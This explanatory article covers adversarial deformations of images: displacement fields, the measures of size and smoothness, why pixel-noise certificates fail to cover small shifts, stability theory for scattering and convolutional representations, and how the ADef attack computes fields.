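# Imperceptible Adversarial Deformations of Images and Certified Robustness Against Them

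## What an adversarial deformation is and when it counts as imperceptible

An adversarial deformation is a slight geometric distortion of an image, chosen so that an image classifier changes its answer while a person still sees the same picture. It often moves parts of the image by less than the width of one pixel. It is one kind of adversarial example, a subject that machine learning researchers have studied intensively since 2013.

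A computer stores an image as a grid of numbers. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, the format of the handwritten digits in the standard test collection MNIST, is 784 numbers between 0 and 1, one for the brightness of each pixel. A colour image has three numbers per pixel. A classifier is a function that takes these numbers and returns a score for each category, and its answer is the category with the highest score. Most classifiers in this literature are neural networks, which get their parameters from training on labelled images.

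Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change to an image's pixel values that would make a network give a chosen wrong label, and found a very small one for every network and image they tried. For AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, the average distortion was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. They named the altered images adversarial examples. Below, "pixel noise" means an adversarial change of this kind, which alters pixel values but leaves every pixel in its place, although the change is not random.

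Researchers measure pixel noise with a norm, a single number that summarizes all the changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one value. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is the straight-line distance between the original and changed images if each is treated as a point with 784 coordinates. If noise changes one pixel by 0.03, another by 0.04 and no others, its ℓ∞ norm is 0.04 and its ℓ2 norm is 0.05. *ADef* (Alaifari, Alberti and Gauksson, 2018) gives the common ℓ∞ limits as 0.1 to 0.3 for MNIST digits and 2/255 for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand categories.

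### Moving pixels instead of repainting them

An adversarial deformation changes where the points of an object land in a picture. Geometry determines these positions, while lighting and material determine how bright each point is. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues take this distinction from computer graphics in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (2018) and observe that most earlier attacks changed only brightness.

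The recipe for the movement is a displacement field, written τ, which gives every pixel position p a small two-dimensional shift τ(p). (Papers also call it a vector field or a flow field.) The deformed image x^τ comes from the original image x by the rule

x^τ(p) = x(p + τ(p)).

The new image's value at position p is the old image's value at p + τ(p). If τ points one pixel to the right everywhere, each position takes the value of its right-hand neighbour, so the picture moves to the left, opposite to τ.

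The point p + τ(p) usually falls between pixels, where the original image has no value. Bilinear interpolation, which Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, describe as the most common way to fill the gap, takes a weighted average of the four nearest pixels, with more weight on the closer ones. Suppose a pixel has the value 0.2, its right-hand neighbour 0.6, the pixel below it 0.4 and the pixel diagonally below to the right 1.0. The field shifts the reading point half a pixel to the right and a quarter of a pixel down. The horizontal weights are then 0.5 and 0.5, the vertical weights 0.75 and 0.25, and their products give the four pixels the weights 0.375, 0.375, 0.125 and 0.125. The new value is

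0.375 × 0.2 + 0.375 × 0.6 + 0.125 × 0.4 + 0.125 × 1.0 = 0.475.

A shift of little more than half a pixel changes the value from 0.2 to 0.475. The weights are nonnegative and add up to one, so the result lies between the smallest and largest of the four values. A deformed image therefore never contains a brightness outside the valid range, which some methods for finding pixel noise can produce.

A field τ is adversarial for an image x if the classifier labels x correctly but gives x^τ another label. Attack programs search for such fields by following the gradient of the classifier's scores, the direction in which the scores change fastest. Alaifari and colleagues allow only fields that never point outside the frame. Strictly, this rules out even a sideways shift of the whole image, because some edge pixels would need values from outside the frame, but papers still use translation as the standard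 simple example.

### How far, and how smoothly

The displacement size δ is the largest distance that the field moves any pixel:

δ = max over p of ‖τ(p)‖.

Alaifari and colleagues measure each shift by its ordinary length. In *Efficient Certification of Spatial Robustness*, Ruoss, Baader and colleagues (2021) also consider other measures, and report most of their results for the larger of the horizontal and vertical components. Under that measure, a limit of half a pixel lets a pixel move up to 0.71 pixels diagonally, so two papers with the same half-pixel limit may allow different sets of fields.

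A given δ also means different things at different resolutions. Alaifari and colleagues count an attack as successful if it moves no pixel by more than three pixels. Three pixels is one per cent of the width of a 299-pixel-wide photograph, but more than a tenth of the width of an MNIST image. δ doesn't depend on what is in the picture. A field can move pixels around within a patch of uniform sky without changing the image. Two fields of quite different size can therefore produce the same deformed image, so δ is not a distance between images. Alaifari and colleagues acknowledge this and use δ as a proxy.

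The smoothness bound γ limits how much neighbouring shifts may differ. For every pixel p and each of its four neighbours q (above, below, left and right), Ruoss and colleagues require

‖τ(p) − τ(q)‖∞ ≤ γ,

which means that neither the horizontal nor the vertical parts of the two shifts may differ by more than γ. A translation gives every pixel the same shift. The difference between neighbours is zero, so a translation has γ = 0 however far it moves the picture. Rotating an MNIST digit by 10 degrees about its centre carries the corners of the frame more than three pixels, yet neighbouring shifts differ by only about 0.17 in either coordinate (the sine of the angle). At the opposite extreme is a chessboard field, which shifts the white squares one pixel to the left and the black squares one pixel to the right. It has δ = 1 and γ = 2, and it turns a straight vertical edge into a ragged comb.

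The chessboard shows why a limit on δ alone is not enough. Ruoss and colleagues note that moving every pixel independently by at most one pixel can already give a pixelated image that anyone would recognise as unnatural next to the original. They show a digit deformed this way beside one deformed by a smoother field with larger shifts, which looks like ordinary handwriting. A limit on γ alone is not enough either, because a translation could still push the object out of the frame.

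When γ is very small, the deformation is almost a translation. At γ = 0.001, the smallest limit that Ruoss and colleagues test, the shifts of neighbouring pixels may differ by at most 0.001 pixels in each coordinate. Opposite corners of an MNIST image are 54 steps apart, so their shifts can differ by at most 0.054 pixels in each coordinate. With γ = 0.1, they can differ by up to 5.4 pixels, which allows the image to bend and stretch.

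Other papers get smoothness without a hard limit. Xiao and colleagues add a penalty to their search that grows with the differences between neighbouring shifts, and Alaifari and colleagues blur the field with a Gaussian filter as they build it. *SRAW-Attack* (2026), which deforms radar images, moves a limited number of control points and uses a spline, a smooth interpolating surface, to set the shifts everywhere else. So "smooth" can refer to a strict bound, a preference or a by-product of the method, and only the strict bound defines a set of fields that a proof could cover.

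A perfectly smooth deformation field can still fool a classifier. A translation is perfectly smooth because it moves every pixel by the same amount. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) tests vision transformers, a widely used type of image network, on translations alone. It uses every shift on a grid, either in whole-pixel steps up to six pixels or in half-pixel steps up to three. An image counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly at every shift. Under this worst-case test, a small standard model's accuracy fell by 25 per cent in relative terms, and a larger one's fell by 14 per cent.

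### Three meanings of "imperceptible"

Papers on adversarial examples use "imperceptible" for three properties: a small value of some norm, a viewer's inability to tell two images apart, and an unchanged true label. They often switch between these meanings. Alaifari and colleagues acknowledge that the meaning "varies" and that closeness in an ℓp norm generally counts as a sufficient substitute.

A change usually counts as imperceptible if its norm is small, because a program can compute the norm. For pixel noise the norm is mostly ℓ∞ or ℓ2, and for deformations it is δ, with or without a measure of smoothness. But the pixel norm is a poor proxy for what a person would see. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) argues that closeness in such a norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right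 problem?* (2022) gives an example of each failure: people can hardly notice a slight rotation that produces a large norm, while deleting a few important edges can change what they see even though the norm is small.

Some recent papers avoid the word "imperceptible". *RAID* (2025), a collection of attacked images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, includes measurements of image difference but does not call its changes imperceptible, because a low measured difference does not show what people can see. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) is just as careful about pixel noise with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. That noise scored 0.067 on average on LPIPS, a learned measure of image difference, and was visible on close inspection in a minority of images. Cropping the picture by two pixels and resizing it, a harmless smooth deformation with a δ of a pixel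 or two, scored 0.074.

In ordinary speech, a deformation is imperceptible if a viewer can't tell the deformed image from the original. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, prefer "indistinguishable" because it makes the comparison with the original explicit. They also allow for degrees, since an attacker may be content if viewers usually miss the change. Early papers on pixel noise made claims of this kind. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), for example, describes the first ImageNet adversarial examples as indistinguishable from the originals to the human eye. Whether a given deformation is imperceptible in this sense depends on the viewer, the screen, the viewing time and whether the original is there to compare, and only tests with people can settle it.

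An attacker who only has to keep the true label unchanged has more freedom than one whose changes must be imperceptible. The viewer may notice that the picture has been altered, as long as it still shows a cat. Gilmer and colleagues call such a change content-preserving and give the example of someone who streams a boxing match illegally and distorts the video to get past an automatic copyright filter. The audience can see the odd cropping but does not mind, so the distortion does not need to be invisible.

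If people cannot tell two images apart, they will give both the same label. The reverse does not hold, since a 7 shifted two pixels to the left looks different but is still a 7. A small norm does not guarantee that a change is imperceptible or that it preserves the label, even for deformations, because a displacement field can bend one shape into another. Alaifari and colleagues point to one of their successful attacks on MNIST, in which the top of a 4 has curved a little towards the shape of a 9. If the bending goes far enough, the classifier's new label is no longer a mistake.

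A better norm would help, but *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) shows that constructing a perfect one is as hard as solving the recognition problem itself, so every norm in practical use is a compromise. Under a perfect norm, images with the same true label would always be closer together than images with different labels. A classifier could then label any new image without error by giving it the label of the nearest known example.

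### Certificates and certified accuracy

Failed attacks do not prove that a classifier is safe on an image, because a better search might succeed. A certificate is a proof that no change within a stated set alters the classifier's answer on that image. For pixel noise, the set might be all changes with an ℓ∞ norm up to 8/255. For deformations, it might be all displacement fields with δ up to 0.5 and γ up to 0.1, which is an infinite set, so testing cannot cover it. Some certificates hold with certainty and others with a stated probability.

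Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and for which a certificate exists. It can underestimate the share on which the classifier is both correct and stable, since a proof method may fail on an image where the classifier is stable. Accuracy under attack can overestimate that share and, as *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes, can never be lower than certified accuracy. For example, if a classifier labels 90 of 100 test images correctly, the best known attack changes the label of 20 of these, and a verifier finds proofs for 55, then the classifier is both correct and stable on between 55 and 70 images.

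Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, stress that a certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If the classifier is wrong about the original image, the certificate guarantees that it stays wrong throughout the set. Even a correct prediction can become wrong within the set if some of the altered images have a different true label. Tramèr and colleagues examined an MNIST classifier with a certified accuracy of 87 per cent for pixel noise up to an ℓ∞ norm of 0.4, a generous limit. They altered digits by hand, within that limit, so that human labellers saw different digits. The classifier kept its original answers, as the proof guaranteed, and agreed with the humans on only 12 per cent of the altered images.

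### From pixel noise to displacement fields

Battista Biggio and co-workers also treated the evasion of classifiers as a minimisation problem in 2013, independently of Szegedy and colleagues and with computer security in mind, as Brau and colleagues recount. Most later work on attacks and defences kept to pixel noise and ℓp norms.

Work on geometry started from a different question, how far a classifier's answer survives ordinary movements of the object. *Manitest* (Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) introduced a general way to measure this, whereas earlier measures had covered a single kind of movement, a single type of classifier or artificial test patterns. It scores an image by the size of the smallest combination of translation, rotation and scaling that changes the label. Plain ℓ2 distance between pictures is unsuitable for measuring that size because it stops reflecting further movement once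 the object no longer overlaps its old position. A short slide and a long slide with a large turn can then come out equally far from the original. *Manitest* instead adds up the small changes along a gradual path from one picture to the other. In its experiments on natural images, standard convolutional networks were not invariant even to slight combinations of the three movements.

Translation, rotation and scaling together take four numbers to describe. A free displacement field takes two numbers per pixel, or 1,568 for an MNIST digit, so an attacker has far more deformations to choose from. *ADef* is based on Tandri Gauksson's 2017 master's thesis at ETH Zurich, which developed adversarial fields of this kind. Xiao and colleagues published a method with a different search algorithm in early 2018.

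Certificates took longer to develop. By 2020, proof methods existed for rotations and for combinations of a few standard transformations, and that year Ruoss and colleagues produced the first for free displacement fields. Work on certifying the simpler transformations has continued. For example, the 2026 method from Cohen and colleagues at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA was developed for networks that detect runways as an aircraft comes in to land.

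## Why small displacements cause large pixel changes and escape noise certificates

Proofs and defences against pixel noise generally do not cover small deformations. At a sharp edge in an image, even a very small shift changes pixel values a lot, so an imperceptible deformation can far exceed the noise limits in common use.

### How much a shift changes a pixel

Take a straight vertical edge, with brightness 0 on the left and c on the right. The number c is the contrast of the edge. The last dark pixel has the value 0, and its right-hand neighbour has the value c. If a displacement field moves the reading point of the dark pixel to the right by δ, where δ is less than one pixel, bilinear interpolation gives

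(1 − δ) × 0 + δ × c = cδ.

At an edge between pure black and pure white, c is 1, so a shift of δ pixels changes the pixel's value by δ. The usual noise limit for photographs is 2/255, or about 0.0078, so a shift of 0.0078 pixels reaches it. At a softer edge with a contrast of 0.2, it takes a shift of 0.039 pixels. The limit for MNIST digits is much larger, at 0.3, but a shift of 0.3 pixels still reaches it at a black-and-white edge.

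Small shifts can change pixel values more at corners and dots than at straight edges. If the reading point of a single white pixel on a black background moves by δ both sideways and downwards, the white pixel's weight falls to (1 − δ)². The pixel's value therefore drops by 2δ − δ², nearly twice as much as at a straight edge. No pixel can change by more than this when each coordinate of the shift is at most δ, because the original pixel's weight is always at least (1 − δ)².

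A pattern of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, is the extreme case. If the stripes continue beyond the frame, a shift of one pixel turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black. In a 28 by 28 image, the change has an ℓ∞ norm of 1 and an ℓ2 norm of 28 (the square root of 784), the largest possible for images of that size, yet both images show the same stripes. A shift of half a pixel is more conspicuous than a shift of one pixel because it gives every pixel the average of black and white, turning the stripes into uniform grey.

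Ordinary photographs lie between the single edge and the stripes. When Alaifari and colleagues attacked a photograph classifier with shifts of at most 0.6 pixels on average, the largest pixel change averaged 0.20, about 26 times the limit of 2/255.

### How a classifier's score responds to a shift

A large change in pixel values need not change the predicted label, since the classifier may not depend on those pixels. Whether the label changes depends on the margin m, the score of the correct category minus the score of a rival. The classifier will not choose that rival as long as m is positive.

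The effect of a small displacement field on the margin follows from the chain rule. Moving the reading point at position p by τ(p) changes the pixel's value by about ∇x(p)·τ(p), where ∇x(p) is the gradient of the image: how fast brightness changes per pixel of movement, horizontally and vertically. Each unit of change in that pixel's value changes the margin by ∂m/∂x_p, the classifier's sensitivity to the pixel. Multiplying the two and adding over all pixels gives

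m(x^τ) ≈ m(x) + Σ_p (∂m/∂x_p) ∇x(p)·τ(p).

For a colour image, the sum also runs over the three colour channels. Because each term is a product, a shift affects the margin only where the classifier is sensitive to the pixel and the image varies around that pixel. Alaifari and colleagues use this formula to explain why the fields their attack finds are concentrated along the edges in a picture.

A linear classifier on a single row of seven pixels can illustrate this. The row goes from dark to light through one intermediate pixel, and beyond each end the brightness stays the same as at the end pixel. The slope at a pixel is half the difference between its two neighbours. The classifier's margin is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus 1.55.

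| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Weight | 2 | −2 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 2 | −2 |
| Slope of the image | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Weight × slope | 0 | 0 | −0.15 | −0.3 | −0.15 | 0 | 0 |

The weighted sum is −1.5, so the margin is 0.05 and the classifier is right. The classifier is most sensitive to the four flat pixels, but shifting their reading points has no effect. Shifting the reading points of the three middle pixels to the right by 0.1 lowers the margin by 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, to −0.01, which changes the label. The new middle values are 0.23, 0.53 and 0.8.

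Pixel noise can shift every pixel in the same row in the direction that lowers the margin. Noise of size ε therefore lowers the margin by 11ε, where 11 is the sum of the weights' absolute values. Noise of about 0.0045 is enough to bring the margin to zero, and almost three quarters of its effect comes from the flat pixels, which no small deformation can change.

Small effects add up over a whole image. With 200 such rows and a margin of 1.2 instead of 0.05, a shift of 0.01 pixels brings the margin to zero, because 200 × 0.6 × 0.01 = 1.2. No pixel changes by more than 0.003, which is less than one of the 255 brightness steps. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* made the corresponding argument for pixel noise, that a linear score adds up many individually negligible changes.

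The effects add up only if the field can point the right way in each place, and a smoothness bound limits how quickly its direction can change. If the weights of the three middle pixels are −1 in the top 100 rows and +1 in the bottom 100, translating the image has no net effect because the two halves cancel. A field that moves the top half to the right and the bottom half to the left recovers nearly all of the effect, and it can change direction gradually. If the signs alternate from row to row, however, the field has to alternate too, and shifts of 0.01 in opposite directions need a smoothness bound γ of at least 0.02. With γ = 0.001, only a twentieth of the effect is left. The protection from a limit on γ therefore depends on how finely the classifier's sensitivities vary across the image.

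### Why neither certificate implies the other

A noise certificate covers the ball of images within some ℓ∞ distance ε of the original. Neither this ball nor the set of images produced by permitted deformations contains the other, except at sizes too small to be useful.

Deforming a uniformly grey image leaves it unchanged, because every weighted average of equal values is the same value. Any classifier therefore passes a deformation test on that image, and passing is no evidence that it is robust to noise. But at a full-contrast edge, a shift of only 0.05 pixels changes a pixel's value by 0.05, which puts the image outside the noise ball of size 8/255 (about 0.031).

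Two very simple classifiers on the seven-pixel row show that the gap concerns the certificates themselves:

- One classifier has the margin 0.54 minus the value of pixel 4, which comes to 0.04. Noise up to 8/255 can't bring that to zero, so a noise certificate exists. Moving the reading point 0.2 pixels to the right raises pixel 4 to 0.56 and changes the label.
- Another has the margin 0.21 minus the value of pixel 1, which comes to 0.01. Noise of 0.02 changes its label. No shift of up to two pixels does, since every value within reach is 0.2.

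A noise certificate does cover deformations whose shifts are too small to change any pixel value by more than ε. For ε = 8/255, the corner calculation puts the limit at about 0.016 pixels in each coordinate for any image. The limit is larger for blurred images. If adjacent pixels, including diagonal neighbours, never differ by more than 0.05, the same certificate covers shifts up to about 0.39 pixels. But one sharp corner is enough to bring the limit back down, and the deformations that Ruoss and colleagues set out to certify involve shifts of 0.3 to 0.5 pixels.

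These limits apply only to what a noise certificate proves. Training a network against noise may still make it harder to deceive with deformations, as it did in the MNIST experiments of Alaifari and colleagues.

### Why a larger noise ball does not repair the gap

Enlarging the noise ball until it contains every permitted deformation does not solve the problem. For half-pixel shifts at full-contrast edges, ε must be at least 0.5. At that size, the ball around every image contains the same uniform grey image, because every pixel value between 0 and 1 is within 0.5 of the middle value. The classifier gives this grey image a single label, so only images with that label can be certified. On a test set with ten equally common categories, certified accuracy therefore cannot exceed 10 per cent for any classifier.

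Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, raise the same objection for changes of camera position. They accept that a sufficiently large ball might contain the resulting images, but argue that it would also contain so many others that the bounds become too loose to prove anything. They illustrate this with a sketch and cite earlier work for evidence. The grey picture strengthens this objection to a hard limit, at least for half-pixel shifts of high-contrast images.

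A better fix gives each pixel its own range. On the seven-pixel row with shifts up to half a pixel, pixels 1, 2, 6 and 7 stay fixed. Pixel 3 can take values from 0.2 to 0.35, pixel 4 from 0.35 to 0.65 and pixel 5 from 0.65 to 0.8. Together these ranges form a box that allows no change where the image is flat. Ruoss and colleagues show how to compute the narrowest possible ranges. For greyscale images with no smoothness bound, the box is exact because each pixel can shift independently, so every combination of values in the box is reachable.

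When the field must be smooth, the box contains images that no permitted field produces. For example, a classifier's margin might be the value of pixel 4 minus the value of pixel 3, minus 0.1, which is 0.2 on the original row. A translation that moves the reading points up to half a pixel right raises both pixels equally and leaves the margin at 0.2. Moving them half a pixel left lowers pixel 4 to 0.35 and leaves pixel 3 unchanged, so the margin falls to 0.05. The classifier is therefore right for every translation up to half a pixel. But the box also contains a row in which both pixels are 0.35, where the margin is −0.1. No translation produces that row, because the reading point of pixel 3 would have to move half a pixel right while that of pixel 4 moved half a pixel left. A proof that uses only the box can't exclude this row, so it fails to certify the classifier against these translations.

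Bounding each colour channel separately creates another mismatch. At an edge between black and white, sampling a point between the two pixels always gives grey, because red, green and blue change together. Separate ranges for the three channels also allow bright red or blue pixels along the edge.

Tests on real networks show how much an oversized input set hinders certification. Ruoss and colleagues tried to certify 100 MNIST images for one small network with shifts up to 0.4 pixels. A fast verifier, which replaces each step of the network with simpler linear bounds, certified 6 images using the box alone and 77 when the constraints of a smoothness bound of 0.001 were added. A slower verifier that represents the network exactly certified 89 with the box alone and 99 with the added constraints. For at least 89 images, then, the box contained no image with a wrong label, so most of the fast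 verifier's failures came from its own approximations, which get worse as the input set gets wider. Some surplus images do change the label, and even those that don't make certification harder by widening the set. However, the bound of 0.001 also makes the statement to be proved much weaker, since it allows little more than translations.

### What the theory of stability to deformation guarantees

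Because pixel values measure deformation poorly, a classifier could first convert the image into another list of numbers that changes little when the image deforms slightly. Mathematicians call such a list a representation, and they began studying the stability of representations before anyone had built an adversarial deformation.

A representation can be unaffected by translation and still change greatly under a small deformation. *Group Invariant Scattering* (Mallat, 2011) illustrates this with the Fourier transform, which describes a picture as a sum of waves. The strengths of those waves stay the same when the picture shifts sideways. Stretching the picture by one per cent barely changes a pattern with 10 waves across the frame, which ends up with about 9.9. But a pattern with 1,000 waves ends up with about 990, so its strength appears at quite different frequencies. The change grows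 with the amount of stretching multiplied by the frequency, so even a small stretch can cause an arbitrarily large change in a fine enough pattern.

Mallat's remedy, the scattering transform, groups frequencies into bands that get wider as the frequency rises. Each band's upper limit is roughly twice that of the one before, so 1,000 and 990 waves usually fall into the same band. The transform filters the image with wavelets, short waves that each respond to one band and one direction. It then takes the size of each response, dropping the sign or phase, and averages it over a window of width 2^J. Because averaging loses detail, the transform also filters the sizes with wavelets and repeats the same steps. The result resembles a convolutional neural network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, but its filters are fixed rather than trained.

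For this transform, written S, Mallat proved a bound of the form

‖S(x^τ) − S(x)‖ ≤ C × N(x) × (2^(−J) sup|τ| + L sup|∇τ| + sup|Hτ|).

Here sup|τ| is the largest shift, δ. TheSteepest slope of the field is sup|∇τ|, the continuous counterpart of the smoothness bound γ, and sup|Hτ| measures how abruptly the slope changes. L is a logarithmic factor, N(x) is a technical measure of the image's size, and C is a constant that does not depend on the image or the field. The theorem requires slopes of at most 1/2, which prevents the field from folding the image over itself.

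The bound divides the displacement size by the window width. With a 32-pixel window, translating the striped picture by one pixel adds only 1/32 to the bracket, even though it changes the pixel values by the largest possible amount. The other terms in the bracket depend on how the displacement varies across the image. Mallat also proved that the transform never increases the ℓ2 distance between two images, so it is stable to noise.

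Nicola and Trapasso (2022), in *Stability of the scattering transform for deformations with minimal regularity*, studied how smooth the field must be for the bound to hold. It holds if the slope of the field varies in a controlled way, even when the field is less smooth than Mallat assumed. It can fail if only the shifts are small. In their counterexample for one-dimensional signals, they take a signal and a field and repeatedly squeeze both to half their width. Each squeeze also halves the largest shift but leaves the slopes unchanged. After ten rounds, the shifts are about a thousandth of their original size, yet the scattering transform still changes by more than a fixed amount for every window width.

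A limit on γ restricts the slopes of a deformation field but not how those slopes vary, and Nicola and Trapasso describe this case as open in the continuous theory. For signals with no detail finer than some limit, they prove a bound with an extra factor that grows more slowly than any power of the highest frequency. The proof relies on an estimate that is known in one dimension and that they expect to hold in higher ones. An image on a pixel grid has such a limit on detail, so the lack of a proven bound in terms of shift and slope alone, without the extra factor, may matter little in practice.

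Trained networks are a harder case, because training chooses the filters. Bietti and Mairal (2017), in *Group Invariance, Stability to Deformations, and Complexity of Deep Convolutional Representations*, built a representation with the structure of an ordinary convolutional network and proved that it changes by at most

(C₁ sup|∇τ| + C₂ sup|τ|) ‖x‖.

C₂ shrinks as the last layer averages over larger regions. C₁ grows with the size of the patch each filter covers, relative to the resolution of the layer below. For images, it grows as the cube of that size, so doubling the patch size can make the bound eight times weaker. Bietti and Mairal see this as a reason to use small 3 by 3 filters, as many modern networks do.

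The stability guarantee for a classifier that computes its score from this representation weakens as the classifier's norm grows, because the norm bounds how much the score can change for a given change in the representation. If a deformation moves the representation by 0.01, a classifier with norm 2 changes its score by at most 0.02. With norm 200 the limit is 2, which may be far more than the margin. Bietti and Mairal obtain a similar bound for ordinary networks with ReLU units, which keep positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Their bound uses the product of the layers' spectral norms instead of the classifier's norm, where a layer's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch its input. Ten layers with a factor of 1.1 give a product of about 2.6, and ten layers with a factor of 2 give 1,024.

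Nothing in ordinary training keeps this product small, and Bietti and Mairal note that the norm is hard to control for general convolutional networks. So a successful attack on a trained network does not contradict the theory. The theorems also do not provide a certificate for a given photograph, which would require numerical values for the constants and a result smaller than the margin. They do show which design features help, especially averaging over wide regions and using filters with small patches.

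### What training does to stability on average

Mallat and others had suggested that networks learn to ignore small deformations during training. Petrini, Favero and colleagues (2021), in *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets*, tested this with random smooth fields. (A diffeomorphism is a smooth deformation that a smooth deformation can also undo.) They built each field from sine waves with random strengths, left out the finest waves, and fixed the frame so that nothing moved at the border. They then compared two changes in the network's output, one caused by the deformation and one by random noise that altered the pixel values by the same overall amount:

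R = typical ‖f(x^τ) − f(x)‖² / typical ‖f(x + noise) − f(x)‖².

Before training, R was about 1 in every architecture tested, so a smooth deformation disturbed the output as much as noise did. After training, leading architectures of the time reached values between 0.01 and 0.1 on four image datasets. Since R compares squares, a value of 0.01 means that the deformation moved the output a tenth as far as the noise did. In fully connected networks, whose design does not encode which pixels are neighbours, R rose with training.

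Across 15 architectures trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories, the error rate on test images was roughly 0.2 times the square root of R. An R of 0.01 therefore corresponds to an error rate of about 2 per cent, and an R of 1 to about 20 per cent. The correlation between the logarithms of R and the error rate was 0.97.

This does not show that accurate networks are safe from deformations, because R is a ratio and can fall when a network becomes more sensitive to noise. That explains part of the fall in R. With more training data, sensitivity to noise always rose, while sensitivity to deformations rose in some networks and fell in others. Absolute stability to deformations predicted accuracy much less well than R did. The fields were also random, and Petrini and colleagues distinguish such typical deformations from the worst-case ones that attackers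 look for. A network can be stable under nearly all smooth fields of a given size and still change its answer under a carefully chosen one.

They measured R at an average displacement of about one pixel because, at smaller displacements, the result depended on the interpolation method, which is how a program reads an image between its grid points. Many adversarial deformations are that small, so the choice of method matters for them.

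### Where first-order reasoning fails

The chain-rule formula assumes that the image has a well-defined slope at every pixel. Under bilinear interpolation it usually does not, because the slopes to the left and right of a grid point can differ. This problem occurs exactly where every small deformation starts, because the undeformed image is sampled at the grid points.

Bounja and Sakat (2026), in *Tangent incompleteness under coupled image transformations*, work out the consequences. If the reading point moves along one axis by t, with t less than one pixel in either direction, the value of the pixel changes by exactly

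t × (right − left)/2 + |t| × (right − 2 × centre + left)/2,

where the words stand for the values of the pixel and its two neighbours. The first term is the ordinary slope that the chain rule uses. The second has a kink at zero, since it is the same for a shift to the left as for a shift to the right.

Pixel 3 of the seven-pixel row has the neighbours 0.2 and 0.5, and both terms have the coefficient 0.15. A shift of t to the right changes the pixel by 0.3t, and a shift to the left does not change it. The slope of 0.15 is the average of the two rates, 0.3 and 0, so it is wrong in both directions. Making the shift smaller does not help, because the missing term shrinks at the same rate as the term in the formula.

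The row's linear classifier nevertheless got the right answer earlier because two kinks cancelled. Pixel 5 has a kink of the same size with the opposite sign, and the two pixels had equal weights. If pixel 5's weight is zero, the formula predicts that a shift of 0.1 to the right lowers the margin by 0.045, but the actual drop is 0.06. Bounja and Sakat give a general test for whether the kinks cancel, which depends jointly on the image and the classifier's sensitivities.

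An even smaller example of theirs, with three pixels, shows how the missing term can decide the label. Two margins both start at 0.12 and have the same slope, 0.1, so the slope alone cannot distinguish them. One changes by 0.1t and the other by 0.1t − 0.2|t|. For shifts t drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, the first margin never becomes negative, but the second does whenever t is below −0.4, which happens in 30 per cent of cases.

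The separate effects of two movements on a pixel do not always add up to their combined effect. Suppose a rotation would move the reading point of pixel 3 to the right by 0.1 pixels, and a translation would move it to the left by the same amount. The rotation alone raises the pixel's value by 0.03 and the translation alone leaves it unchanged, so adding the two effects predicts a rise of 0.03. But together the movements cancel, and the value does not change. Knowing exactly how a classifier responds to each movement separately is therefore not enough to predict its response to both, even for very small movements. Bounja and Sakat derive a correction that accounts for the combined shift at each pixel.

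In their experiments on 96 CIFAR-10 images, the correction cut the typical error in the predicted change of margin by 83 per cent for a linear approximation of the network and by 40 per cent for the network itself, compared with adding up separate effects. Most of the remaining error came from the network's own curvature. They also predicted label changes for 256 photographs, half of them chosen because the classifier was already close to changing its answer. They applied 64 combinations of rotation and translation to each photograph, with neither coordinate of the translation exceeding 0.4 pixels and the rotation moving no point more than 0.4 pixels. Adding up separate effects gave a wrong prediction in 11.97 per cent of cases, and the corrected formula did so in 10.23 per cent. A direct method, which runs the network on a much smaller movement in the same direction and extrapolates, was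 wrong in 10.00 per cent.

The kinks come from bilinear interpolation. Bicubic interpolation, which fits a smoother surface through more pixels, showed no comparable first-order error in the reported checks. Cutting off brightness values at 0 or 1 can create similar kinks, even without any displacement.

The error matters less for attacks than for certificates, since an attacker can run the classifier on the deformed image and see whether the label has changed. In a search over rotations and translations of 512 CIFAR-10 images, the corrected formula led to 51 label changes, compared with 41 when Bounja and Sakat added up separate effects. A certificate must cover every permitted field, so even if the formula is accurate for most small fields, a proof also needs an upper limit on the remaining error over all permitted fields. Bounja and Sakat have no numerical value for that limit at the sizes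 they tested, and they do not claim to certify any network.

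## Experiments that search for adversarial displacement fields

In 2018, two research groups published programs that find an adversarial displacement field for nearly every image that an ordinary classifier gets right. The programs are ADef, by Alaifari and colleagues, and stAdv, by Xiao and colleagues. Both are white-box attacks, meaning the attacker has a copy of the network and can compute how its scores respond to every pixel. The networks in the experiments below were not trained to resist attacks.

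### How ADef computes a field

ADef adapts DeepFool, an earlier attack that adds noise to pixels. DeepFool treats the classifier as linear near the image, computes the smallest change that would give two labels equal scores, applies it, and repeats the process from the result. ADef does the same but shifts pixels instead of changing their brightness.

The program starts from the margin m between the correct label and a rival. For each pixel position p it also needs an arrow d(p), which gives the rate at which the margin falls as the reading point moves horizontally and vertically. The chain-rule formula supplies these arrows. To a first approximation, a field τ brings the margin to zero if

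Σ_p d(p)·τ(p) = m.

This is a single equation, but a photograph of 299 by 299 pixels has 178,802 unknowns, two for each pixel, so infinitely many fields solve it. ADef takes the least-squares solution, the field with the smallest sum of squared shifts:

τ(p) = m d(p) / Σ_q |d(q)|².

Every pixel moves along its own arrow, and the pixels with the longest arrows move farthest.

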